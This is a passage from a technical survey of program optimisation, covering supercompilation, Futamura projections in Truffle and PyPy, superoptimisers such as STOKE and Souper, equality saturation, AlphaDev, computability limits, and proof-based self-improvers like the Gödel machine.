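Turchin discovered the projections independently and saw them as part of a broader pattern, the metasystem transition. Such a transition joins several copies of a system, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism that examines, controls and modifies them. His 1977 book *The Phenomenon of Science* presented these transitions as the basic steps of evolution. Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's *Towards Higher-Level Supercompilation* quotes a later formulation of his, in which repeated transitions create "a multilevel hierarchy of control" capable of complicated behaviour. Turchin hoped that supercompilers would gain power in this way.

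The Futamura projections fit the definition of a metasystem transition. In the second projection, one copy of the specialiser controls another, and the third involves three copies. Glück and Sørensen credit Turchin with defining all three projections this way. But the hierarchy stops producing anything new once `cogen` reproduces itself, so stacking identical copies does not by itself make the system increasingly powerful.

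Supercompilers are also harder to apply to themselves than offline specialisers, because driving, folding and the whistle depend on the expressions that come up during the run. In 1996 Turchin, Andrei Nemytykh and Victoria Pinchuk presented a self-applicable supercompiler, but it accepted only a restricted subset of Refal. In 2009 Glück still counted supercompilers among the online specialisers that were not fully self-applicable.

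One way round this is to apply an offline specialiser to a supercompiler. The result can produce the same residual programs as the supercompiler in less time, but it can't produce better ones. Full self-application would have the same limit. If a correct supercompiler specialises its own code to a program *p*, the resulting tool may run faster, but it must return exactly what the supercompiler would have returned for *p*.

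Klyuchnikov and Romanenko did get better output from a hierarchy, by giving the upper level something new to do. Their example tests whether a doubled number is even:

```
even(double(x, Z))

double(Z, y)    = y
double(S(x), y) = double(x, S(S(y)))
```

The answer is always `True`. But the second argument of `double` grows at every step, so an ordinary supercompiler generalises it and produces a program that still contains `False`. In the two-level version, the upper supercompiler responds to the whistle by looking for a smaller expression that could replace the current one. It uses the lower supercompiler to check whether the two are equivalent. Here it discovers that it can start again from `even(double(n, Z))`, which folds back to the beginning. The residual program has no `False` left in it:

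```
f(Z)    = True
f(S(x)) = f(x)
```

Even when the new expression is equivalent to the old one, folding can produce an incorrect program if the new expression needs more function calls, so the lower supercompiler also has to compare the numbers of calls.

This example supports a weaker version of Turchin's claim. A second level can add power, but here the power came from a crude search that the researchers designed, which tried every smaller expression as a replacement until one worked. They built only two levels, because their safety check relied on an ordinary supercompiler at the bottom, and they had not yet found a way to ensure that the upper level always stops.

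### Truffle and PyPy

The first projection has had the most practical success. Two widely used systems, Truffle and PyPy, let developers write an interpreter for a language and get a compiler with little extra work. Both compile while the program is running, which gives them information that Futamura's scheme did not use.

Truffle is part of GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in many languages. A Truffle interpreter represents the user's program as a tree. It replaces general operations in the tree during the first runs with versions for the types it has encountered, such as addition for integers only. When a function has run often enough, GraalVM's compiler partially evaluates the interpreter with respect to the function's tree and turns the result into machine code. If a text string later appears where there had been only integers, execution switches back to the interpreter.

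In 2017 Thomas Würthinger and colleagues compared Truffle implementations of JavaScript, Ruby and R with established implementations. On their benchmarks, JavaScript ran at 0.83 times the speed of V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Ruby ran 3.8 times faster than on JRuby, and R ran five times faster than on GNU R. V8 was by far the strongest competitor, since Google had spent years optimising it for JavaScript alone. The comparisons cover whole systems, so they don't show how much of the difference was due to partial evaluation.

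PyPy uses a related method called meta-tracing. An ordinary tracing compiler records the operations in one pass through a frequently executed loop and compiles that record. PyPy instead records the operations the interpreter performs while running such a loop in the user's program. The interpreter's developers mark the variables that hold the current position in the user's program, much as binding-time analysis marks static variables. Because these variables have known values at each point in the recording, PyPy can remove the work of decoding instructions. This leaves the loop's own operations and some checks that later passes follow the same path.

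On the PyPy project's own benchmarks, PyPy is about three times as fast on average as version 3.11 of the standard Python interpreter. The gain in Thoma's matrix multiplication test was about four times as large, because PyPy speeds up pure Python loops especially well.

Neither system applies its specialiser to itself. In Truffle, the second projection could give each language a ready-made compiler and shorten the wait for compiled code, but that code would run no faster.

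## Searching for the best code: superoptimisers and equality saturation

A compiler's rewrite rules record improvements that programmers thought of, whereas a superoptimiser searches for improvements itself. It takes a short piece of code, generates alternatives, discards those that compute something different and keeps the best of the rest. This requires a set of candidate programs, a test of equivalence and a way to rank them. C. W. Fraser had combined all three by 1979, eight years before the word "superoptimizer" appeared. His is the earliest such work known to Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (*Souper*, 2017).

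### Trying every program

Massalin, in *Superoptimizer* (1987), set out to find the shortest program for a given function. The tool read a piece of machine code and generated every sequence of instructions from a table, first of length one, then of length two and so on, until it found a match. One test case was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Programmers normally write it with comparisons and conditional jumps. A C compiler for the Motorola 68020 processor used nine instructions, while the search found a version with four and no jumps. On Intel's 8086, three are enough:

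```
cwd          ; dx = -1 if ax is negative, otherwise 0
neg ax       ; ax = -ax, and carry = 1 unless ax was 0
adc dx, dx   ; dx = dx + dx + carry
```

The input is in the register `ax`, the answer ends up in `dx`, and the carry is a one-bit flag that arithmetic instructions set. The last line computes −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 for a negative input, 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive input. None of the three instructions corresponds to a comparison in the original, so a compiler that improves code piece by piece would be unlikely to produce this sequence.

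The speed of the equivalence test limited the length of programs the search could cover. Massalin's first version turned each candidate into a Boolean formula, which allowed about 40 candidates a second and programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few inputs instead, which raised the rate to 50,000 a second. For the sign function, these inputs began with −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always return the same answer or return their argument. Passing the tests did not prove a program correct, so Massalin checked the survivors by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one. The tool also skipped any sequence containing a part known to have a shorter equivalent, such as the same copy instruction twice in a row.

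Even so, exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. Suppose a processor has 100 instruction forms, counting each choice of operands separately. There are 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, programs of five instructions, and a computer that tests a billion programs a second can test them all in ten seconds. There are 10²⁰ programs of ten instructions, which would take the same computer about 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the search by only one and a half instructions in the same time.

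Massalin's tool found programs of 12 instructions in several hours, but only by searching a much smaller space. At 50,000 tests a second, it could run 900 million tests in five hours, which would cover all 12-instruction programs only if there were fewer than six choices for each instruction. Massalin had to restrict the search to 10 to 15 types of instruction, according to *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012).

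One way to deal with the slow search is to run it once and reuse the results. Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, used an exhaustive search to find jump-free instruction sequences for GCC. Sorav Bansal and Alex Aiken later filled a database with replacements for sequences of up to six instructions, so a compiler only had to look them up.

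### Denali: searching only among correct programs

Nearly all the programs an exhaustive search generates are wrong. Denali, which Rajeev Joshi, Greg Nelson and Keith Randall developed at Compaq in the early 2000s, avoided generating them. It started from the given code and a list of axioms, such as that multiplying by 2 is the same as shifting the bits one place left. It used these to derive equivalent forms of the code, and used a solver to check whether any could run within a given number of clock cycles.

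This let Denali handle longer programs and more types of instruction, but its results could be no better than its axioms. Schkufza and colleagues doubted that experts could write down every useful axiom in advance, and gave an example that an expert might well have missed.

### STOKE: a random walk through wrong programs

Their example came from STOKE, a superoptimiser that gives up any guarantee of finding the best program. It makes random changes to a program and usually keeps those that lower its cost. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016), an early attempt to have a machine learn which changes to try, writes the cost of a candidate *R* for a target program *T* as

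cost(*R*, *T*) = *w*ₑ × eq(*R*, *T*) + *w*ₚ × perf(*R*)

Here eq measures how far the candidate's outputs are from the target's, perf estimates its running time, and the two weights set their relative importance. STOKE runs both programs on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ, so a nearly correct program gets a lower eq than a completely wrong one. It also gives most of the credit for a correct value in the wrong register. It can run up to 500,000 tests a second, whereas a theorem prover managed fewer than 100 equivalence checks a second. STOKE therefore calls the prover only for candidates that pass every test.

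A change can replace an instruction, its operation or one of its operands, or swap two instructions. STOKE accepts the changed program with probability

min(1, *e*^(−β × (new cost − old cost)))

and otherwise keeps the old one. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. With β = 0.1, the value in the experiments, it accepts a change that raises the cost by 10 about 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 50 less than 1% of the time. The occasional bad step lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve.

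Small steps from compiled code led only to the sort of code that GCC produces. A really different method usually has to be built up next to the old one, making the program slower and slower until the old one can be removed, and a random walk almost never gets that far. Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search in two. The first phase starts from random instructions and considers only correctness, and the second speeds up the correct programs that the first finds.

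On a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, STOKE produced 11 instructions that ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of GCC at its highest setting, and slightly faster than the library's hand-written version. GCC's code built a 128-bit product from four multiplications, while STOKE's used a single instruction that returns all 128 bits. An exhaustive search would have had little chance of finding this code, because the processor has almost 400 types of instruction, which gives about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences of 11 before counting the choice of operands.

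The random search depends on giving partial credit to programs whose output is partly correct. One benchmark rounds a number up to the next power of two, so the correct answer contains a single 1 bit. A program that always returns zero gets only that bit wrong and receives a nearly perfect score. The first phase failed on this and two similar problems, though the second still improved the compiled code. STOKE also can't change loops as a whole. On a loop through a linked list, it improved the instructions inside but left a pointer in memory that GCC kept in a register, and its version was slower than GCC's.

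### Souper: finding what LLVM misses

Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation instead of machine code. It picks an instruction that returns an integer and traces its inputs backwards, collecting the calculation and any facts established by branches. It then looks for a replacement that takes less computation, using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all hold. The solver proposes a combination of instructions that works for some input, then checks whether any other input gives a different result. If one does, Souper excludes that candidate and tries again. Souper tries constants and existing values before anything that needs a new instruction.

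One function in Sasnauskas and colleagues' account shows what this can find:

```
unsigned g(unsigned a) {
    switch (a % 4) {
        case 0: a += 3; break;
        case 1: a += 2; break;
        case 2: a += 1; break;
    }
    return a & 3;
}
```

The expression `a & 3` gives the remainder after division by 4. Every path through the switch leaves a remainder of 3, so Souper reduces the function to `return 3`.

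Running as an automatic pass in LLVM, Souper found about 7,900 different optimisations while compiling LLVM and Clang, and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller but 2% slower. Most of the size reduction came from proving that the developers' internal checks could never fail, and the reduction was much smaller with those checks switched off. On a standard set of integer benchmarks, Souper made five programs faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0.

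These losses are odd because in this mode Souper only replaced calculations with constants. The researchers hadn't fully explained them, but found that the changes had altered LLVM's inlining decisions. Improving each fragment separately doesn't guarantee a better program when later passes respond to the changes. The first build with Souper took 88 minutes instead of 13, but a cache of earlier results cut later builds to 14.

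Souper has been more useful for suggesting optimisations that developers then add to a compiler by hand. It examined 15,846 code fragments from the Windows kernel to find improvements for Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler, and found more efficient versions of 935. Developers wrote 40 new rules based on the most common ones, which made the kernel about 0.1% smaller.

Souper's discoveries apply only to particular constants and integer sizes, so turning them into general rules takes more work. The tool Hydra did this with program synthesis, and *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) later applies language models to the same task.

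Adding a rule to LLVM itself is also difficult. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 19 such tasks that people had already completed. One task began with a report that LLVM could simplify a check on the lowest bit of 4 shifted right by *x* places. That bit is 1 only if *x* is 2, so LLVM could test `x == 2` directly. The human developer's rule covered every power of two and numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all 1s. One agent's rule left out numbers like 15 and one kind of shift. No agent matched the human developers on both correctness and speed, though the agents used models that have since been superseded.

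### Equality saturation

Ordinary rewriting discards the old expression when it makes a new one, so the order of rewrites can matter. For example, a compiler may replace the multiplication in (*a* × 2)/2 with a faster shift, giving (*a* << 1)/2. It can then no longer cancel the two 2s, which would have reduced the whole expression to *a*. Equality saturation avoids this problem by keeping both versions.

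It stores them in an e-graph, a data structure that researchers invented for theorem provers in the late 1970s. An e-graph groups equivalent expressions into classes, and the inputs of each operation are classes rather than particular expressions. Willsey, Nandi and colleagues (2020), in *egg*, use (*a* × 2)/2 as their example. At the start, each class has one member:

```
A: a        T: 2        M: A × T        R: M / T
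```

Four rules, which hold in ordinary arithmetic for nonzero divisors, then add to the graph:

1. *x* × 2 = *x* << 1 adds `A << O` to class M, where O is a new class containing 1.
2. (*x* × *y*)/*z* = *x* × (*y*/*z*) adds `A × Q` to class R, where Q is a new class containing `T / T`.
3. *x*/*x* = 1 merges Q with O.
4. *x* × 1 = *x* merges R, the class of the whole expression, with A.

```
A: a,  M / T,  A × O
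T: 2
M: A × T,  A << O
O: 1,  T / T
```

Applying the rules again would add nothing, so the graph is saturated. Its eight entries represent infinitely many expressions, since class A contains *a*, *a* × 1, *a* × 1 × 1 and so on. The last step, extraction, picks the member of the class that needs the least computation, which is *a*. The shift is still in the graph, but it didn't prevent extraction from finding *a*. If the rules run to saturation, their order makes no difference, so the pass-ordering problem disappears for everything the rules can express.

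Rewrite rules must hold for the program's own arithmetic. The rule (x × y)/z = x × (y/z) fails when integer division rounds down, since (3 × 3)/2 is then 4 but 3 × (3/2) is 3. A compiler therefore has to attach conditions to such rules.

The e-graph saves much space by sharing parts between expressions, but it can still grow exponentially. If the rules allow numbers to be added in any order and grouping, there are about 17.6 billion ways to write a sum of ten different variables. The e-graph represents them all with 1,023 classes, one for each non-empty subset of the variables, and about 57,000 entries. For 20 variables, it needs about 3.5 billion entries. Tools therefore often stop at a time limit, and what they have found by then can depend on which rules ran first.

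Extraction can be difficult too. If each part of an expression has its own fixed weight, such as its running time, a simple pass from the bottom up finds the version with the lowest total. But a program can compute a value once and use it twice, so the best choice in one place may depend on choices elsewhere.

### From egg to a production compiler

Until 2020, researchers had to build a new e-graph for almost every application. The egg library gave them a faster, general one. Merging two classes can make other expressions equal, because if *b* = *c* then *f*(*b*) = *f*(*c*). Older tools worked out these consequences after every merge, which could take most of the running time. The egg library finds all matches for the rules first, then makes the changes and repairs the graph in one batch. It can also attach facts to a class, such as a known constant value. Willsey and colleagues report that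 egg was orders of magnitude faster than earlier implementations in their case studies.

Cranelift, a compiler back end of about 200,000 lines (Fallin, Sharp and colleagues, *ægraphs*, 2026), has used a restricted form of e-graph since 2022. Fallin (2026) describes the problem that led to it. Suppose a program reads a pointer from memory, adds an index and reads the value at that address, then does all of this again. Removing the second read of the pointer makes the two additions identical, and merging those makes the two reads of the value identical. Cranelift used to remove repeated reads and merge identical calculations in separate passes, so this example needed three passes over the function, and longer chains would have needed more.

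Cranelift now keeps writes to memory and other side effects in their original order but moves most other operations into a graph, where identical ones merge. It applies rewrites in the graph, then puts the operations it needs back into the program. The graph contains no cycles, and Fallin (2023), in *ægraphs*, says the process takes only a few linear passes over the code. Cranelift gives up full saturation for this predictable compile time. Fallin now regards freeing operations from fixed positions as more fundamental to the design than storing several equivalent versions, so Cranelift's success is weak evidence about how full equality saturation would perform in production.

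### Tensor programs

Most of a neural network's running time goes on a few operations on large arrays called tensors. This suits superoptimisers, because a sequence of three or four operations can account for much of that time. For matrices *A*, *B* and *C*, *A* × *B* + *A* × *C* equals *A* × (*B* + *C*), apart from rounding, and the second form needs one matrix multiplication instead of two.

TASO, which Zhihao Jia and colleagues presented in 2019, finds such equalities automatically. It generates small graphs of up to four operations, compares their outputs on random inputs and uses a general solver to check the matches against a list of axioms. It then uses the equalities to search for a faster version of a whole network. The optimised networks ran up to 2.8 times as fast as they did with existing systems. When Willsey and colleagues repeated part of the axiom check, the solver took 24.65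 seconds and egg took 1.56.

TASO takes the code for each operation as given. Mirage, a later system, also searches for ways to divide the work within a graphics processor and can create new combined operations. The Mirage paper reports speed-ups of up to about 3.3 times over existing systems. With either system, many networks gain less than the reported maximum.

### AlphaDev

In 2023 Daniel Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, which learns to search by playing a game. At each move the player sees the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory, then adds an assembly instruction. The reward depends on how well the program sorts its test inputs and how short or fast it is. A neural network estimates which moves are promising, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go.

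AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Its program for five numbers had 42 instead of 46, and its program for four was no shorter than the benchmark. Programmers added code based on these results to LLVM's standard C++ library. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for short sequences, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements. A long sort spends most of its time dividing up the data and uses the short routines only at the end, so speeding them up has little effect on the total time (Amdahl's law).

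The 70% also overstates what the learned search contributed. The library's old routines used conditional jumps and the new ones didn't. Removing these jumps is a well-known way to speed up short sorts and probably explains much of the gain. Within two months, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster program for three numbers. In 2025 Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack showed that a carefully pruned enumeration descended from Massalin's method could also produce competitive short sorting programs.

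Language models can now propose whole assembly programs. *SuperCoder* (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning and tested it on a benchmark drawn from 8,072 programs. The model achieved an average speed-up of 1.46× over GCC's highest optimisation setting, but 5% of its programs failed their tests.

### What the search can reach

Except for the language models, these tools work on small pieces of code and choose from possibilities that people defined in advance. STOKE's programs had at most 50 instructions and no loops. Souper stops when it reaches a read from memory, a floating-point operation or a call to another function. The rules given to egg determine which programs it can consider. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) argues that these restrictions limit how much such optimisers can gain.

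The best code these tools can find can still be much better than a programmer would expect, as the multiplication routine from OpenSSL showed. But the representation rules out many of the largest improvements. For example, the recursive function `add2`, which adds two numbers by calling itself up to a million times, could be a single addition. STOKE and Souper can't find that improvement because they don't analyse repeated calls, and egg could find it only if someone supplied a rule for it.

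## What computability theory rules out, and self-improvers with proofs

Every optimiser described so far misses some improvements. More rules and better searches reduce the number missed, but no design can find them all. This limit stems from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever on a given input. Alan Turing published a proof in 1937 that no program can do this for every program and input.

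In modern terms, the proof starts by supposing that a function `halts(p, x)` always correctly determines whether program `p` stops on input `x`. We could then write a program `d(p)` that calls `halts(p, p)`, runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text as input, `d` would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so `halts` can't exist.

### No perfect optimiser

No optimiser can always return the smallest program equivalent to the one it receives, because we could use it to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program `p` stops on an input `x`, we could give the optimiser a program `q` that runs `p` on `x`, discards the output and stops. If `p` runs forever on `x`, so does `q`, and the optimiser would return the smallest program that runs forever, which is a single instruction that jumps to itself. If `p` stops, so does `q`, and the optimiser would have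 to return something else.

Any correct optimiser leaves some program larger than it needs to be, so somebody can always write a better optimiser, if only by adding that program as a special case. Compiler writers jokingly call this result their full-employment theorem.

### Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in his doctoral dissertation of 1951. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial property of what other programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It must also concern the program's behaviour, so the length of its text doesn't count. Take this function:

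```
q(n) = 1 if p stops on x within n steps, otherwise 0
```

The function `q` always finishes, because it gives up after `n` steps. If `p` never stops on `x`, then `q` returns 0 for every `n`, and an optimiser could replace it with the constant 0. But an optimiser that recognised every such case would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem also rules out a perfect test of whether two programs are equivalent. Similar arguments rule out perfect tests of whether a line of code can ever run and whether two pointers can refer to the same memory. A compiler therefore has to leave code alone when it can't tell whether a change is safe, since a missed improvement only leaves the program slower, while a wrong one breaks it.

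Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program, so no optimiser could find one. He showed how to construct such a function for any chosen degree of speed-up, such as cutting a running time of *t* steps to log *t*. Every program for the function can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but a finite number of inputs, and the replacement can be sped up in the same way, without end. Blum built these functions to prove the theorem, though, and they don't resemble ordinary software.

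### What the theorems leave open

These results rule out a single method that works perfectly on all programs, but they don't limit how much faster a given program can become. They also don't apply to some restricted kinds of program. For example, the loop-free integer code that Souper handles has inputs of fixed size, so a solver could in principle check every input.

Yampolskiy counts Rice's theorem as an obstacle for a self-improving system that searches through arbitrary programs, because no test can tell in every case whether a program is, say, very intelligent. He accepts that a system can avoid this problem by testing programs it has designed for a purpose.

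Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself and solves it, the rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) contains a more careful version of this idea. One fixed program with the same outside resources can simulate the whole process, including the rewrites, so a system can't compute anything previously uncomputable by rewriting itself. This doesn't limit speed or usefulness. For example, replacing `add2` with `add1` computes nothing new but can save a million function calls. The paper treats proving an improvement in utility as a separate matter.

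### Levin's universal search

Some methods are optimal in a weaker sense, up to a constant. Leonid Levin published the earliest, Levin search, in 1973. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two factors of a large number, where multiplying them confirms the answer. It runs every possible program at once and checks each one's output.

The method depends on how it divides the time. A program that is *l* bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of it. The fractions add up to at most 1, provided that no program's code is the beginning of another's. If some program would find and check the answer in *t* steps on its own, Levin search finds an answer in at most 2ˡ × *t* steps. For a program that needs one microsecond, this gives:

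| Length of the program | Slowdown factor | Time limit for Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | About 1.1 × 10¹² | 13 days |
| 100 bits | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Massalin's three-instruction sign function is 40 bits long, and 100 bits is less than 13 bytes of machine code. But the factor depends only on the program, not on the size of the problem. Levin search therefore has the same growth rate as the best program for the task, even if nobody has discovered that program.

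Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that researchers have successfully applied Levin search, with care, to some difficult machine-learning problems. Levin search doesn't suit tasks where checking a solution is slow. For matrix multiplication, Hutter knew of no way to check a result faster than the best multiplication algorithm could compute it.

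### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplicative factor by searching for proofs. It starts with a slow program or a formal specification, *p**, and an input *x*, and runs three processes side by side:

- The proof search gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system, from the shortest upwards. When it finds a proof that some program *p* always gives the same output as *p** and never takes longer than a bound *bₚ*, it adds *p* and *bₚ* to a list.
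- Another 10% goes on calculating the listed bounds for the input *x*, to find the program with the lowest.
- The remaining 80% goes on running the best program found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each restart, the algorithm switches to the current best.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), which builds on this algorithm, describes its main idea as searching all proofs instead of all programs. For every program *p* with such a proof, the total time satisfies

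time(*x*) ≤ 5 × *bₚ*(*x*) + *dₚ* × (time to calculate *bₚ*(*x*)) + *cₚ*

The constants *cₚ* and *dₚ* depend on *p* but not on *x*.

The factor of 5 comes from the restarts. Suppose the best program needs at most *b* steps. Run lengths double, so the first run long enough for it to finish has at most 2*b* steps, and all the runs up to that point add up to less than 4*b* steps. These runs get only 80% of the time, so the total is less than 4*b*/0.8 = 5*b* steps.

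Matrix multiplication shows how strong this guarantee is. The usual method takes about 2*n*³ steps for *n*-by-*n* matrices, and Volker Strassen's takes time proportional to *n*^2.81. If an algorithm that takes time proportional to *n*² log *n* exists and somebody could in principle prove it correct, Hutter's algorithm already matches it to within a factor of 5 on large enough matrices. Blum's theorem doesn't contradict this, because Hutter's algorithm uses only programs that have a proof.

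The difficulty is how large "large enough" has to be. The constant *cₚ* is 40 × 2ˡ⁺¹ times a term that grows with *l*², where *l* is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters, 2ˡ⁺¹ would already be about 2 × 10³⁰¹. Hutter points out that the proof search doesn't depend on *x*, so someone who used the algorithm repeatedly would need to do the search only once, but even one search would take too long to finish. He hoped that better theorem provers would shrink the constants. He also wondered whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs typically leads to programs that are slow at practical sizes, as the examples he knew suggested.

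Hutter's algorithm is itself short, so applying it to the shortest program that provably computes a function gives a program that is nearly as short as possible and runs within the same time bound. This weakens another argument that Yampolskiy reports, Matt Mahoney's proof that a self-improving program gains very little information. Anyone can reconstruct the *n*th version from the original program and the number *n*, so the *n*th version contains at most about log *n* more bits, or about 20 bits after a million rounds. But if short programs can be among the fastest, a system doesn't need much extra information to become much faster. A system that learns from its surroundings also gains information from them.

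The algorithm can't prove that it always gives correct results. It relies on its formal system, so such a proof would also prove that the system is consistent. By Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hutter credits Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out this limit on the algorithm.

### The Gödel machine

In Levin's and Hutter's methods, the search procedure never changes, so neither can remove its own slowdown. Schmidhuber estimates in *Gödel Machines* (2003) that these slowdowns typically far exceed a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite all its software, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile.

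The machine starts with a problem solver, such as a learning program that controls a robot, and a proof searcher. It also has a utility function, typically the total reward expected from now until the end of its life. Because this total covers only the time remaining, a rewrite that takes years to find may no longer be worth making.

The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designers supply. They describe:

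- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's complete initial software
- what the designers assume about the environment, which can include probabilities
- the rewards, the costs of computing and acting, and the utility function
- the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and logic.

Including the software's own description isn't circular, since a program can print its own text.

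Hutter's algorithm lists proofs, while the Gödel machine runs programs that write proofs and divides its time among them as Levin search does. A short program can write a long proof, so the machine can find some long proofs much sooner than Hutter's algorithm can. These programs can add a line only by quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines or recording what the machine has observed in its own memory, so they can't write an invalid proof. They can also propose code, called `switchprog`, that would carry out a rewrite.

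Before `switchprog` can run, the machine must prove a theorem of this form:

*u*(state at time *t*₁, with the switch on) > *u*(state at time *t*₁, with the switch off)

Here *u* is the utility function. Turning the switch on runs `switchprog`, and leaving it off keeps the existing software running. The time *t*₁ must be slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time. If *t*₁ has not yet passed, the machine waits until then and runs `switchprog`, which may replace the solver, the proof searcher or even the utility function. A new utility function must be better according to the old one.

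The machine needs to prove only which utility is larger, so it may not have to calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's life, so proving that it is worthwhile may be easy. Such a change would be strong self-modification, because the machine would become faster at finding further improvements.

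Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that making it now is better than continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. If waiting were better, that theorem would be false, and a sound proof searcher couldn't prove it.

This result explicitly assumes that the designers can express the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Consistent axioms can still describe the processor or the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite was useful. "Globally optimal" here means only that a rewrite is better than waiting. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will find the best possible program or make any rewrite at all. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions the machine can never prove the theorem it needs.

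### From design to working system

In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's research group who was working on an implementation. Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own internal state about 50 million times a second. He considered that part of the problem solved. But the machine also had to prove things about code that was running at the time, had limited resources and contained the theorem prover itself. Automated reasoning usually assumes that its subject does not change during the reasoning.

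Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible hurdle. Suppose the machine could replace its proof searcher with a slightly different one. The natural argument for doing so is that the new searcher will make only changes it has proved useful, so those changes will be useful. This assumes that whatever the new searcher proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove this in general about its own proofs. The machine would need another way to justify the replacement.

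Yampolskiy adds the procrastination paradox, in which a change made later is as good as the same change made now, so the system puts it off forever. This seems less serious for a Gödel machine with a limited lifetime, since delay usually reduces its reward.

Even if a suitable proof exists, the machine must first find it with its original, slow searcher. In one version of the design, a proof-writing program of *l* instructions, chosen from *K* possible ones, gets 1/*K*ˡ of the search time. With 50 possible instructions and a program of 20, the search could take about 10³⁴ times as long as running that program alone. This slowdown lasts until the machine finds a rewrite that removes it. Schmidhuber suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms at the start, but his *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009) leaves open which ones would make it practical. He also conceded that the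 theorem provers of the time couldn't prove non-trivial theorems in reasonable time without human help. Provers have improved a great deal since then, but a stronger prover still needs axioms that describe the machine's task accurately.

Those axioms are especially hard to write for systems that learn. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that developers judge such systems by noisy measurements, so formal proofs of improvement are hard to obtain. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to extend Schmidhuber's guarantee to language models, but his guarantee covers only rewrites with a verified proof.

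Schmidhuber's main reply to his critics is that people face the same limits. If no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, he argues, "humans cannot do much either". He adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. He also argues that the machine can handle uncertainty, because its axioms can include probabilities and it can prove statements about expected reward.

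These replies rebut the claim that a Gödel machine is impossible in principle, but they are less convincing as a defence of requiring proof, because people adopt many improvements without it. Facebook's engineers could measure that BOLT made their servers faster, and didn't need a theorem about expected utility over the servers' remaining life. A machine that requires such a theorem has to pass up improvements that an engineer would accept after a day of testing. Steunebrink himself was "not too optimistic" that anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait, and thought that developers might have to raise such systems, testing them occasionally and correcting them if necessary.

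Later designs relax the requirement for proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests instead. Wu and colleagues accept a change if statistical evidence supports it, and they limit the risk of error across the whole series of changes. Without that limit, if each of 100 useless changes had a 5% chance of passing its test, about five would be accepted. Stricter tests accept fewer bad changes, but they also reject more good ones and take longer to run.

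## Language-model agents that rewrite programs for speed

A language model can propose a rewrite without proving that it is correct or faster, and ordinary software can then test and time the result. The model can often work out what a piece of code is for and suggest another algorithm for the same job. Compilers and superoptimisers rarely replace one algorithm with another, because their rules and searches deal with individual operations.

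Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation*, give an example that counts the 1s in the binary forms of all the numbers from 1 to *k*. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
int total = 0;
for (int i = 1; i <= k; i++) {
    int x = i;
    while (x > 0) {
        total += x & 1;
        x >>= 1;
    }
}
```

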